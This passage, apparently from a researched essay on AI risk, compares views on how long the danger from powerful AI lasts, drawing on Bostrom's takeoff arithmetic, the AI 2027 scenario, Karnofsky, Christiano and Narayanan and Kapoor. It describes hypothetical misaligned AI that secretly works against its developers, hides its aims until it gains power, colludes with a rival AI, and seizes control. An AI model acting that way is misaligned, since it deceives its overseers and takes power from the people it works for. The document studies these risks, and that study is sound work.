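If each actor has a 50 percent chance of running the dangerous AI, someone will probably run it while only two actors can, before Bergal's scenario begins. If the chance is 1 percent, six actors pose fairly little risk, and the danger comes from the many who follow them.

The reader who suggested 1 percent pointed to laws, natural caution and warning shots that would make the risk common knowledge. The sceptical reader expected no severe warning shots, because an AI smart enough to cause serious damage would also be smart enough to wait. Another commenter had met two people who considered building AGI an important goal, one of whom was "prepared to walk over bodies" to do it. The commenter admitted that two people are a tiny sample. Still, 1 percent seems too low for the first few actors,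 because a company that spends billions of dollars to become able to build AGI presumably means to run it.

The hundredth actor would arrive after about 40 years if 2.5 actors join every year, but after about five years if the number multiplies by six every two years. Both patterns fit Yudkowsky's guess of five followers after two years, so that guess alone doesn't show whether Bergal's scenario is near or far away. One commenter expected costs to fall fastest after a breakthrough with a new algorithm, perhaps within a year, because nobody would yet have found the shortcuts. The same fall might take a couple of years if a well-known algorithm only just works on the world's biggest cluster of chips.

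### What the argument depends on

Cheap hardware matters most for the step from a few actors to many. If dangerous AI continues to need a data centre that only a few companies and governments can afford, the number of actors levels off even if every algorithm is public. Better algorithms weaken this limit. Suppose building dangerous AI costs $10 billion at first. After four years, it would cost about $120 million if the cost fell by two-thirds every year, or $1 million if it fell by 90% every year.

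Leaked knowledge matters most for the first few followers, who already have money and chips and lack only the method. A rival that steals a finished model doesn't have to pay for training. The argument doesn't depend on leaks, however, since rivals working along similar lines may find the same method themselves. Yudkowsky was reluctant to speculate in print about how to build AGI, so he presumably thinks that keeping ideas private can gain at least a little time.

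The spread of capability is dangerous only if alignment is much harder than building. If somebody found an alignment method that took little extra effort while there were still few actors, the same publications and leaks that spread capability would spread the method too. Reckless builders might ignore it, but the danger from everybody else would fall. Someone who expects a workable method within a year of the first build can accept Yudkowsky's dates and still be fairly hopeful. His pessimism depends at least as much on his view of alignment as on his view of how fast rivals catch up.

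He also writes as if the ability to destroy the world were a fixed threshold that one actor after another crosses. But a late and weak actor would face leaders who had had stronger AI for years, so an attack that would have destroyed the world in year zero might fail in year three. The leaders' advantage might be small, however. One of Bergal's commenters imagined a single AGI that costs $10 billion to deploy, a hundred slightly weaker systems at $100 million each and a million weaker ones at $10,000 each. Each group costs $10 billion in total, so the best system would not dominate the others. The commenter added that this would not hold if deployment were very cheap compared with development, because there would then be many copies of the best system.

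Yudkowsky's argument also requires far fewer deployments than the argument from many deployments, because he expects the first misaligned system that somebody runs at full strength to kill everyone. If the first deployment has a 90 percent chance of ending in catastrophe, there is only a 10 percent chance that anyone is left to attempt a second. The number of actors still matters because it determines how soon the first deployment happens. A few actors might all hold back for a year or two, but a hundred almost certainly won't all hold back for long. On this view, the window can be long only if the world can survive the first failure.

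## The view that the first powerful system ends the window

Other writers go further than Yudkowsky and think the first sufficiently powerful system will end the window even if it is aligned, because whoever controls it will be able to stop every other builder. Very few such systems would then be built during the window, perhaps only one.

The standard source for this view is Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), which defines a decisive strategic advantage as a lead in technology and other resources large enough for complete world domination. An actor that used this advantage to suppress all its competitors would create what Bostrom calls a singleton, a world order with one decision-making agency at the top. A singleton could be a tyranny, a single AI, a democracy, or a set of global rules with effective enforcement.

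### From a lead in months to a lead in capability

I. J. Good, a mathematician who had worked on wartime code-breaking with Alan Turing, described the basic mechanism in 1965, before the book was written. He pointed out that designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine that far surpassed people at all such work could design even better machines. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He thought the first such machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to control it.

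Bostrom writes the speed of improvement as a ratio:

rate of improvement = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of skilled effort going into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. At first, people supply nearly all the effort. The system's own contribution overtakes everyone else's at a point Bostrom calls the crossover, and from then on each improvement increases the effort going into the next.

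In one of Bostrom's examples, outside effort stays constant, improvement gets easier as the system gets better, and capability doubles every 18 months until the crossover. The next doubling takes 7.5 months, and capability grows a thousandfold in just under 18 months after the crossover. Taken literally, the equation gives infinite capability at 18 months, but a real system would run into physical limits first. Bostrom offers the example only as an illustration, since nobody knows how the difficulty of improving a system changes in this range.

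The same equation gives the value of a lead. Suppose a rival follows the same path three months behind.

| Leader's position | Leader's capability relative to the rival's |
|---|---|
| Before the crossover | 1.1 times |
| 9 months after it | 1.4 times |
| 15 months after it | 2.1 times |
| 17 months after it | 4.2 times |
| When the leader has grown a thousandfold | more than 120 times |

The lead is three months in every row. If capability had kept doubling every 18 months, the leader would have stayed 1.1 times as capable as its rival. The argument therefore works only if growth accelerates, or is at least very fast compared with the lead.

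Two projects can be going through takeoff at the same time without being close in capability. Bostrom imagines a takeoff that takes nine months to reach the crossover and three more to reach strong superintelligence. If the leader is six months ahead, it reaches strong superintelligence three months before its rival reaches the crossover.

### How far ahead leaders have been

To judge what leads are realistic, Bostrom looked at six technologies that the United States and the Soviet Union both considered strategically important.

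| Technology | United States | Soviet Union | Approximate gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | 1945 | 1949 | 49 months |
| Fusion bomb | 1952 | 1953 | 36 months |
| Satellite launch | 1958 | 1957 | 4 months |
| Human spaceflight | 1961 | 1961 | 1 month |
| Intercontinental missile | 1959 | 1960 | 4 months |
| Missile with several separately aimed warheads | 1970 | 1975 | 60 months |

(The 36 months for the fusion bomb fit the more advanced Soviet design of 1955, not the 1953 test.)

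If takeoff lasts days or weeks, even the shorter leads in this table would probably let one project finish takeoff before the next began. If it lasts decades, several projects would go through it at the same time, even with a five-year gap between them. Bostrom thinks a takeoff of intermediate length could lead to either outcome. The historical gaps therefore support the view only when combined with a forecast of a fairly fast takeoff.

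They also cover only the nearest rival. By Bostrom's dates, Britain had the fission bomb in 1952, France in 1960, China in 1964 and India, the fifth follower, in 1974, 29 years after the United States. Yudkowsky guesses that the fifth follower in dangerous AI will take two years. Bombs need rare materials and large plants, while anyone with a copy of an AI model can run it on suitable chips, so AI followers will probably be faster than the nuclear dates suggest.

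Bostrom suggests mathematical inventions may be a closer comparison. British government cryptographers knew two of the main ideas behind public-key cryptography in the early 1970s, before academics published them in 1976 and 1978. This secret lead of several years gave the British nothing close to a decisive advantage.

The gap stays small when rivals can copy the leader's ideas. Bostrom expects copying to get harder once a rival falls far enough behind, because the leader's methods no longer work on the rival's older systems. Copying would also be harder if an AI did most of the work, because it would have no disgruntled colleagues for competitors to hire or bribe.

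### A worked scenario

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), in *AI 2027*, play the argument out month by month. Their fictional American company, OpenBrain, starts three to nine months ahead of its competitors and uses its AI systems to speed up its own research. A multiplier measures the effect: at 10, the company makes ten months of ordinary progress on algorithms in one month. (Computing power grows at its usual pace, so AI as a whole speeds up by less.)

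By August 2027 OpenBrain's multiplier is 25. Its Chinese rival, DeepCent, is two months behind with a multiplier of 10. In September OpenBrain's multiplier reaches about 50. At that speed, OpenBrain does more than eight years of ordinary algorithmic research in two months.

OpenBrain's safety researchers then find signs that the newest model, Agent-4, is secretly working against them. A committee of company and government representatives has to decide whether to keep using it, and the story splits into two endings.

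In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue after hearing that DeepCent is only two months behind. Agent-4 designs a successor that serves Agent-4's aims. China's AI is also misaligned, and the two systems negotiate a peace treaty that delights people on both sides. Under the treaty, a jointly designed AI replaces both systems and inherits their aims. It kills almost everyone in 2030.

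In the slowdown ending, the vote is 6–4 the other way. OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down and builds models whose reasoning people can read, and it loses its whole lead in doing so. It recovers because the President has merged the other leading American projects into it, raising its share of the world's AI computing power from 20 to 50 percent. OpenBrain eventually builds an aligned superintelligence, while DeepCent, which did not slow down, builds a misaligned one. The two AIs make a deal that mostly favors the stronger, aligned system, and a US-led world government follows.

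The scenario partly supports the view, since one decision about one system settles the future. But OpenBrain never wins on its lead alone. DeepCent has a superhuman AI in both endings, so there are at least two powerful systems, each of which could turn out aligned or misaligned. In the race ending, the rival system doesn't protect humanity, because both systems are misaligned and they cooperate. In the slowdown ending, the world survives DeepCent's misaligned AI because OpenBrain's stronger system is aligned. It also survives Agent-4, a very capable misaligned system, because people catch it in time, though Kokotajlo and colleagues think it very plausible that they would not have.

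A story like this can show that a chain of events is coherent, but not that it is likely. According to this one, the events of 2027 could plausibly unfold up to about five times faster or slower.

### Three ways to close the window

If the leader's AI is aligned, the leader can disable its rivals' projects or force them to accept limits. Alternatively, it can become so much stronger than them that a rival's misaligned system could no longer do irreversible harm. In that case rivals can still run dangerous AI, so the window stays closed only while the leader's defences hold.

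If the leader's AI is misaligned, it could use the advantage to seize power for itself. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) gives this as a reason why racing for a decisive strategic advantage may be a fundamentally flawed strategy for a country.

The leading states might also merge their projects or share control. Bostrom describes an early attempt to share control of nuclear weapons, the Baruch Plan of 1946. The United States offered to give up its monopoly and put nuclear technology under an international agency, provided that the permanent members of the UN Security Council gave up their vetoes on nuclear matters. Stalin refused, since the other members could easily outvote the Soviet Union. Sharing control reduces the number of separate builders, but it closes the window safely only if the shared AI is aligned. Both endings of *AI 2027* include a shared AI, and in one it kills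 almost everyone.

### What happens to the argument from many deployments

If the first powerful system ends the window, the total risk is the risk that this system is misaligned. The argument that somebody will eventually deploy a misaligned system no longer applies, because later systems don't add to the risk.

The first draw might also decide things only some of the time. Let p be the first actor's risk of catastrophe. Let d be the chance that the first actor, having avoided catastrophe, goes on to close the window. If it doesn't, a longer run of draws follows, with risk R. Then

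total risk = p + (1 − p)(1 − d)R

The table takes R to be 84 percent, the risk of the five-year window in the worked example.

| First actor's risk (p) | Certain to close the window | 90% likely to | 50% likely to | Never does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 13% | 45% | 85% |
| 20% | 20% | 27% | 54% | 87% |
| 50% | 50% | 54% | 71% | 92% |

A careful first actor with a 5 percent risk looks fairly safe if it is certain to close the window. If there is a one-in-ten chance that it won't, the total risk rises to 13 percent, most of it from the actors who follow. If the first actor's risk is 50 percent, the same one-in-ten chance adds only four points to a total that was already very high. So the view is reassuring only to someone who expects the first actor to be very safe and very likely to stop or outgrow the rest.

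Later actors also affect p, even if they never run anything. A rival close behind gives the leader a reason to hurry, as it does in the race ending. It also limits how long the leader can spend on safety. A company two months ahead can delay by two months at most before somebody else gets there first, and if it uses all that time, it will have no lead left with which to dominate anyone. A large lead therefore allows more caution and makes it easier to stop the others afterwards.

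### Whether a lead would be enough

A leader might have the power to stop everyone else but not use it. The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949, and may have been able to achieve a decisive military advantage. Bertrand Russell and John von Neumann were among those who advocated launching or threatening a first strike to keep the monopoly, but the government did neither.

Bostrom gives several reasons why human groups hold back. People dislike staking everything on a gamble, they follow moral rules, and conspirators worry that their colleagues will betray them. A war to keep the nuclear monopoly would also have done almost unthinkable harm. A country able to disarm everyone else without hurting anybody would be much more tempted.

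He thinks these reasons might not restrain an AI, which could be a single agent with no colleagues to fear and no aversion to gambling. A misaligned AI with a decisive advantage would therefore probably use it, while people with an aligned AI might hesitate until others caught up. In the formula, d could be well below 100 percent even if the leader had all the power it needed.

Other states would also resist. Christiano argues in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* that an AI lab strong enough to restrict powerful computers worldwide could also dictate a new world order, and that governments would correctly see this as a threat to their existence. He thinks Yudkowsky greatly underestimates how hard it would be for a developer to take over covertly and how strongly governments would respond. This is a good objection to a company's plan to win by overwhelming power, but a weaker one if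 the leading government runs the project. It is also less reassuring about misaligned AI, since Christiano accepts that an AI catastrophe may well look like an abrupt coup.

In a guest note for KatjaGrace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), part of the online reading group on Bostrom's book, Christiano also questioned whether one project could outcompete the rest of the world. New technologies usually spread, because their owners gain more by selling them than by hoarding them. He estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need to become roughly 10,000 times more productive to outcompete everyone else. By the same arithmetic, a project spending $100 billion would need a hundredfold gain, so the growth of AI budgets has weakened this objection.

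One reader replied that a project only has to overpower the world's armies or steal efficiently, not outproduce the world. Others discussed the Spanish conquests of the Aztec and Inca empires, in which a few hundred men defeated states of millions. Disease and large numbers of local allies helped the Spanish, so the conquests are weaker evidence of what technology alone can do. Kokotajlo answered that an AI could find human allies too.

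People who expect a short lead to be decisive usually imagine the leader's AI facing today's armies. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who co-wrote the growth model discussed earlier, argues in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of *Situational Awareness*, that whoever leads on superintelligence will have a decisive military advantage. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes him as finding it plausible that a lead of "mere months" could be enough during a rapid intelligence explosion, and that the advantage would hold even against nuclear deterrents.

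*Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that very advanced AI might overwhelm a country with current AI but not one whose AI is only slightly behind. In a close race, the rivals that matter most are only slightly behind. *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition* (2022) says that even a large enough lead may have to last for some time before it has any effect.

How soon the first powerful system could end the window depends on the route to power. The blogger pimpale estimates in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* that a country would need two to five years after gaining a sufficient AI lead before it could carry out a disarming nuclear strike. That is much longer than OpenBrain's lead of three to nine months. A companion post, *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, assesses proposed routes by the materials they require and how long an actor would need to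 control the AI. Cyberattacks require only computers, so they could work much sooner than routes that involve building new weapons.

In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) argues that a lead of 0.3 to 3 years could be enough for such an advantage, even without a sudden jump, if AI speeds up technological growth by 10 to 100 times. Three years at ten times the normal pace, or 0.3 years at a hundred times, would contain thirty years of ordinary progress. The argument fails if ideas also leak ten or more times faster than before.

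A rival can close a gap overnight by stealing the leader's model. In *AI 2027*, Chinese spies copy OpenBrain's Agent-2 in under two hours. Yet six months later the Chinese company DeepCent is still progressing at only half OpenBrain's pace, mainly because it has less computing power. One theft doesn't fix a shortage of chips, so a rival with too few would have to keep stealing, or might instead attack the leader's chip supply. In the story, Chinese hawks urge action against Taiwan, which makes more than 80 percent of America's AI chips, and American officials ask for plans to strike Chinese data centres.

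The leader might also run out of improvements to make. Kokotajlo and colleagues note that if ordinary research would reach its limits in five to ten years, research a hundred times faster would reach them in about 18 to 37 days. A rival a few months behind could then catch up. If the leader can already stop everyone else at that level, it has those few months to do so. Otherwise its rivals soon have systems about as strong as its own, and the draws continue.

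## The view that safe AI closes the window step by step

Safe AI could make each year less dangerous than the one before, even if no single system ends the window. Paul Christiano and Holden Karnofsky are the best-known defenders of this view. Karnofsky co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and joined the AI company Anthropic in 2025. Both expect aligned systems to do more and more of the work to make AI safe and protect the world from unsafe AI.

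### Christiano's reply to the pivotal act

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano argues that aligned AI can speed up alignment research, demonstrate the danger, and use up the "free energy" that an unaligned AI might otherwise use to grow explosively. This free energy consists of resources and opportunities that nobody has exploited yet, such as insecure computers or easy profits. If aligned systems have already secured the computers and taken the profits, a new misaligned AI grows more slowly, and people have longer to notice it.

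Christiano expects AI to gain useful abilities before overwhelming ones, so he disagrees with Yudkowsky's view that an AI too weak to stop all other builders achieves nothing. He thinks AI will get better at improving AI gradually, by doing research much as people do. By the time it can double the pace of AI research, he thinks it should also be able to speed up alignment research greatly. He also expects that before any AI can overpower humanity with nanotechnology, other systems will have either transformed research or killed everyone "in more boring ways".

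A system might hide its abilities until it was strong enough to win. Christiano replies that developers constantly train AI to do impressive things, and this training weeds out systems that hold back. This is a good reason to expect some warning about AI's abilities, but a weaker reason to expect warning about its aims, since a system could hide its aims while showing everything it can do.

The two also disagree about whether people could check alignment research done by an AI. Yudkowsky doubts it, while Christiano points out that checking work is much easier than producing it in almost every field. But Christiano accepts that companies can probably build valuable products without solving alignment, so ordinary commercial failures won't force them to solve it in time. Researchers would have to rely more than usual on careful reasoning, which is harder to check than a working machine.

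Christiano still thinks powerful AI has a good chance of permanently disempowering humanity, and that governments may respond badly even if everyone agrees about the risk. Once AI has a large impact, he expects the world to become unrecognisable within years rather than decades, with a real chance that it takes only months. If it takes months, safe AI will have little time to reduce the danger in stages.

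### Racing through a minefield

In 2022, Karnofsky wrote about what he calls the deployment problem, the question of what someone should do if they may be about to build extremely powerful and perhaps dangerous AI. They might cause a catastrophe if they hurry, but if they wait, somebody less careful might cause one instead. Even if they build a safe system, others may still be building dangerous ones.

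He compares this to a race through a minefield in which a single mine can endanger all the racers. The cautious racers have to go slowly enough not to set off a mine, but fast enough that nobody else's AI can overpower them. His condition for success is that, at any given time, the cautious actors together can contain the incautious ones, either by preventing the deployment of misaligned AI or by preventing deployed systems from causing a catastrophe.

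Karnofsky lists six kinds of action that would help:

- Alignment: developers build systems with limited aims, use AI systems to check one another, and look inside models for signs of danger.
- Threat assessment: researchers measure how dangerous AI is and show others the results. They might deliberately train a model to behave badly so that they can study it. Finding that the danger was low would also help, because cautious actors could then move faster.
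- Avoiding races: two companies that would both rather go slowly could share safety information or even merge, if competition law allows it.
- Selective information sharing: developers spread safety techniques widely, but are careful about whom they show their most impressive results. They keep the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) secret, because anyone who steals them has more or less stolen the system.
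- Global monitoring: companies commit to not deploying systems that fail agreed safety tests, and governments later turn these commitments into law and watch for dangerous projects abroad.
- Defensive deployment: cautious actors release their systems once they are confident that these are safe, and then do so quickly. Safe systems can find and fix security holes, and they compete with misaligned ones for money and allies.

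Karnofsky doesn't want cautious actors to give up building AI, mainly because of defensive deployment. If they gave up, incautious actors would probably end up with the strongest systems. He also warns that cautious actors will be biased towards believing their own systems are safer than other people's.

*Against SURA* (Alexander, 2026) describes a more recent version of this strategy, called Plan C, as a backup to the global pause Alexander would prefer. The leading companies that take alignment seriously would pause together for as long as their joint lead over the next company lasts. During the pause, they would use AI on the brink of superintelligence to do alignment research, then release a system just before the others caught up. Like Karnofsky's strategy, Plan C relies on cautious actors working together, but its outcome depends more on a single launch than on a gradual decline in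 risk.

### A hazard that keeps shrinking

Karnofsky's condition suggests treating the yearly hazard as the product of three factors: the number of powerful systems that incautious actors deploy, the chance that each is dangerously misaligned, and the chance that cautious actors fail to contain a misaligned one. If incautious actors deploy ten such systems a year, one in five is misaligned, and containment fails for one misaligned system in twenty, the hazard is 10 × 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.1, or 10 percent a year.

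Monitoring lowers the first number, alignment research lowers the second, and defensive deployment lowers the third. The hazard is the product of the three, so if each falls by a fifth every year, the hazard falls by almost half each year (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 is about 0.51). The danger can therefore shrink quickly without a pivotal act.

If the hazard halves exactly each year, the yearly figures are 0.1, 0.05, 0.025 and so on. Their sum never exceeds 0.2, so the total risk never exceeds 1 − exp(−0.2), or about 18 percent. The table compares this with slower declines from the same starting hazard.

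| Yearly fall in the hazard | Risk over 5 years | Risk over 10 years | Risk if the run never ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 63% | 100% |
| 10% | 34% | 48% | 63% |
| 50% | 18% | 18% | 18% |

A window like this has no sharp end. In the bottom row, the remaining risk drops below 1 percent after five years and below 0.1 percent after eight, so whether the window lasts five years or eight depends on how low the risk must be for the window to count as closed.

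Half of the total hazard in the bottom row comes in the first year, when safe AI has had the least time to help. If the hazard stays at 10 percent for two years before it starts to halve, the total risk rises from 18 to 26 percent.

If the number of incautious deployments doubles every year, the hazard from each one must fall by three-quarters a year for the total hazard to halve each year. Containment also has to stay reliable throughout. If it failed for half the misaligned systems in the first year, instead of one in twenty, that year alone would carry a 63 percent risk.

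### When builders can skip the cost of safety

Alignment research doesn't lower the hazard until builders use the results. Karnofsky imagines a case where alignment is fairly easy, and a safe system takes only about 10 percent more effort to build than a dangerous one. He still finds the situation "pretty nerve-wracking", because many players might try to build AI without making that extra effort.

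Suppose twenty equally strong builders each independently have a 10 percent chance of skipping the extra work. The chance that at least one skips it is 88 percent. If one careless builder is enough to destroy the world, the world is in great danger even when the method takes little extra work. But there is also a 96 percent chance that at most four skip it, which would leave the careful builders with at least 80 percent of the total strength. So people who agree about how many builders will adopt the method can still disagree about the danger, depending on whether they think a large careful majority can contain a small careless minority.

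Careless builders might not stay a small minority, since skipping safety work saves time. If the extra 10 percent is time rather than money, it adds two months to a twenty-month project, which is as long as OpenBrain's lead over DeepCent in *AI 2027*.

Some builders, even well-intentioned companies with large safety teams, may also believe they have adopted a safe method when they haven't. Making AI safe enough to sell can take much less work than making powerful AI reliably safe. If developers penalise bad behaviour in training, the system might learn to behave well only while people can stop it. Karnofsky calls this the King Lear problem, because it's hard to tell how someone will behave once they have power over you from how they behave before.

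He therefore wants safety measures that are cheap enough for less worried companies to copy. In 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, an interview recorded in July 2025, he argues that a leading AI company is well placed to develop such measures and can also try out policies that regulators might later require of everyone.

Karnofsky thinks many AI companies want to race, because they don't believe in the risks or don't care. He rejects the idea that they would all like to slow down and are waiting for the others. He expects that progress would slow only slightly if everyone who shared his worries left the field. This argument suits his employer, Anthropic, in which he has a large financial stake through his wife, its co-founder and president. He may still be right about the other companies. If so, adoption of safety measures will depend more on low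 costs or legal requirements than on goodwill.

### Herd's objection

Seth Herd, who works on alignment, argues in *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* that disaster could still follow even if all these efforts succeed and every AI does what its owner wants.

He expects the first aligned AGI to follow orders rather than act on the values of humanity as a whole, because following orders is probably easier to achieve and the people in charge of AGI projects like power. If takeoff is fairly slow, the first AGI will not be able to melt the world's GPUs with nanomachines. Its owners would have to sabotage rival projects by hacking them, then watch the whole world for new ones. They may not dare to try, because this might fail or start a nuclear war.

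If nobody stops the other builders, more and more people will own such AGIs, until one owner orders an attack. That owner's AGI could secretly build self-copying factories and develop new weapons, underground or, if necessary, far from Earth. Herd thinks that whoever attacks first probably wins. He compares this to a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the others although all would do better by cooperating. The players play only once, so nobody can punish a betrayal, and the number of players keeps growing.

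The game also favours bad people, because a ruthless owner may risk mass destruction when a decent one would hesitate. The result could be extinction or a permanent dystopia.

Better alignment does not reduce this hazard. Suppose each owner has a 1 percent chance per year of ordering an attack, and every attack succeeds. With nine owners, the risk over ten years is 59 percent. With a hundred, a successful attack is almost certain. If defenders could stop 99 of every 100 attacks, the risk with a hundred owners would fall to about 10 percent. The objection is therefore strongest if attackers have the advantage.

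### What the replies assume about attack and defence

One reader objected that Herd can't assume both that the first attack wins and that a pivotal act is too hard. If an attacker could stop new rivals, a well-meaning owner could use the same abilities to stop everyone else. Herd agreed that the same abilities would work for both, but he worries that good people will delay because the act would be bloody, and that the worst owner will act first. His answer is reasonable, but it makes the argument depend on who is willing to act as well as on the technology.

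Karnofsky would reply that safe systems can contain dangerous ones if the safe systems greatly outnumber them. He told 80,000 Hours that having "90% of resources on the side of good" has usually been enough historically. He thinks it's plausible that attackers will have such an advantage that outnumbering them won't help, but he doesn't think people should assume this by default.

His reply requires the majority to notice an attack in time. In Herd's scenario, the attacker grows in secret. An attacker starting with a tenth of the world's resources would have to double them a little over three more times than the defenders double theirs to catch up. That would be very hard to hide in an economy growing at today's pace, but perhaps not in one full of self-copying factories.

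A critic who later debated Herd argued that threatening the whole world keeps getting harder, because defenders have AI too. Other people's AI can find a cure for a virus made in a basement, and police drones can shoot down an assassin's drone. Naam (2026), in *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer*, likewise thinks that spreading AI widely makes the world safer. He regards concentrated power as the greatest risk and argues that people need broad access to AI to defend critical infrastructure. Defending with widely available AI works best against attacks that each target can repel by itself, such as break-ins to computer networks.

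Herd answers that defence would have to win in every kind of conflict, because an attacker can choose the kind where defence is weakest. Eli Tyre, whom Herd quotes, similarly thinks a pivotal act is necessary if some form of attack favours either the attacker or the more intelligent side, and if somebody can develop and use that attack cheaply or quietly. Showing that defence is strong in one field, such as cybersecurity, therefore doesn't answer the objection.

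Another possible reply is to keep the number of owners small. Nuclear deterrence has held so far, but Herd notes that it has had only nine participants. He thinks the world could survive a handful of governments with superintelligent AI for a while, but not indefinitely unless they found new ways to cooperate. He hopes the first owners will see the danger, declare a worldwide halt to further AGI development and use their own AI to enforce it, while sharing the benefits widely to win over other governments. After discussing the essay with readers, he came to think that the first owners would probably attempt a pivotal act even if it was risky.

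Restricting AI to a few owners creates a different danger. *Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026) puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future at about 23 percent, assuming that superintelligence arrives this century and alignment is solved. Most of that risk involves a head of government, and the estimate rests largely on gut feeling. So Herd's and Naam's solutions each increase the danger that the other man fears most.

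### What Christiano and Karnofsky think now

Karnofsky told 80,000 Hours that humanity was handling AI about as badly as possible, but he still gave roughly even odds that things would go well if people stayed reckless. He imagines a first phase in which AI is about as capable as people and can't take over, even if somewhat misaligned. Most humans with bad values still do useful work, and he thinks such systems could too. A few months of their labour might equal thousands or even millions of years of human work on alignment, measuring the risks and ways to enforce agreements.

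Governments' response had disappointed him since 2023, but technical progress had made him more hopeful. By then, researchers had been able to spend two and a half years studying systems that were clever enough to show early versions of the problems but too weak to take over. Some earlier writers had expected AI to go quickly from the level of a dim human to far beyond the cleverest. The slower pace supports the step-by-step view, though it doesn't show that the next stage will be as slow.

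In the same interview, he described a serious problem with his own strategy. The best plan for a misaligned AI may be to behave perfectly until people have put it in charge of nearly everything. Threat assessment would then turn up little evidence of danger to show anyone. He also said that the world would be in great trouble if almost all AI systems wanted to take over, even for different reasons. Developers who use similar training methods might all produce systems with the same hidden fault, which would leave no safe majority.

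Christiano has become more alarmed about the timing. Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, reports that Christiano puts the risk of an AI takeover within a year closer to 10 percent than to 1 percent. He still hopes that AI systems will work out how to align much stronger ones, but he now thinks labs should pause work on better algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft. Otherwise, if a lab slowed down later for safety, someone else might already be running a stolen copy of its system.

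## The view that there is no single window

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reject the assumption, shared by all the views described so far, that the window opens at some point. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world while people and organisations adapted. They expect AI to transform the economy and society over decades. In their view, the risks also arrive gradually, and no single event starts or ends them.

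Other people accept that there is a window but doubt that there is only one. If a safety method works for one generation of AI and fails for the next, the window closes and then opens again.

### Capability and diffusion

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish what AI can do from what it changes. Steve Newman's *Lab vs. Life* (2025) explains that they divide the path between the two into four steps: researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, people decide to use the products, and organisations, laws and habits adapt to them. The last step, diffusion, is usually the slowest. Faster research doesn't speed it up much, because it depends on people.

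Narayanan and Kapoor think people in risky fields are slow to adopt complex AI because its failures are hard to foresee. One of their examples is a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, sold by the hospital software company Epic. The tool looked accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. Narayanan and Kapoor also reviewed about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting crime or child maltreatment, and found that most relied on decades-old statistical techniques.

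The sepsis tool also supports the opposite conclusion. According to the Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care—but Not Without Human Oversight*, 170 hospitals and other care providers had adopted it since 2017, and it did not need prior approval from the American medical regulator. Many hospitals were therefore using it before outsiders knew how well it worked.

The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, replied in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) that the boldest users set the pace of adoption, while Narayanan and Kapoor look at the most cautious. The reply cites a study in which 76 percent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without waiting for their hospitals' approval. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor answer that such figures usually include a lot of mundane use.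 They cite an American Medical Association survey in which about 12 percent of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 percent the year before. The two surveys probably counted different things.

Future AI might also speed up its own adoption. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) sets out the argument that very capable systems could learn on the job and solve their own deployment problems, which electricity could not do. If so, the decades that earlier technologies took to spread would be a poor guide to how long AI will take.

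### Why there would be no opening date

In *AGI is not a milestone* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor contrast AI with the atomic bomb. The first bomb had obviously worked, and it changed the world at once. They expect AGI's arrival to be neither obvious nor immediately transformative, because they think no particular level of capability has special significance.

Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish capability from power. Capability is how well a system solves the tasks it is given, while power is how much it can change in the world. A system's power depends on the permissions, money and equipment that people give it. For example, a system that can design drugs can't test them on patients unless somebody lets it. They conclude that there is no point in AI development at which humanity can no longer stay in control. Whether a system counts as dangerous would then depend on its surroundings as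 well as its capability, so the same system could be dangerous in one setting and safe in another.

This is a good reason to distrust any exact opening date, but an imprecise threshold can still matter. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, advises people who predict a sudden change to name the milestone that would trigger it, such as AI that fully automates AI research. Doing so gives the window an opening date that others can dispute.

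### Resilience instead of a closing event

Narayanan and Kapoor expect society to manage the risks through resilience, its ability to withstand harm and recover from it. They developed the argument in a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, after the journalist Derek Thompson asked in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026) whether AI is normal at all. Thompson accepted that AI's effects on jobs would be slow, but thought its dangers might justify extraordinary measures, such as stopping companies from releasing some products.

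Kapoor and Narayanan call a measure more extraordinary the more it targets harms nobody has seen yet, restricts people who aren't directly responsible for those harms, or bypasses normal democratic procedure. They object that such restrictions would delay the spread of dangerous capabilities by at most a few months, and would have to become harsher and harsher to keep working. Resilience doesn't depend on keeping anything secret, and people can keep improving it.

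The history of computer security that Kapoor and Narayanan describe partly supports their view. When the first worms spread across the internet, attackers had a large advantage, and fifteen-year-olds could bring down leading websites. Defenders recovered without restricting access to computers. They later gained automated tools that find software flaws far faster than people can, although attackers could download the same tools. But Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the change was painful. Defenders could safely learn from early defeats only because none of them was fatal.

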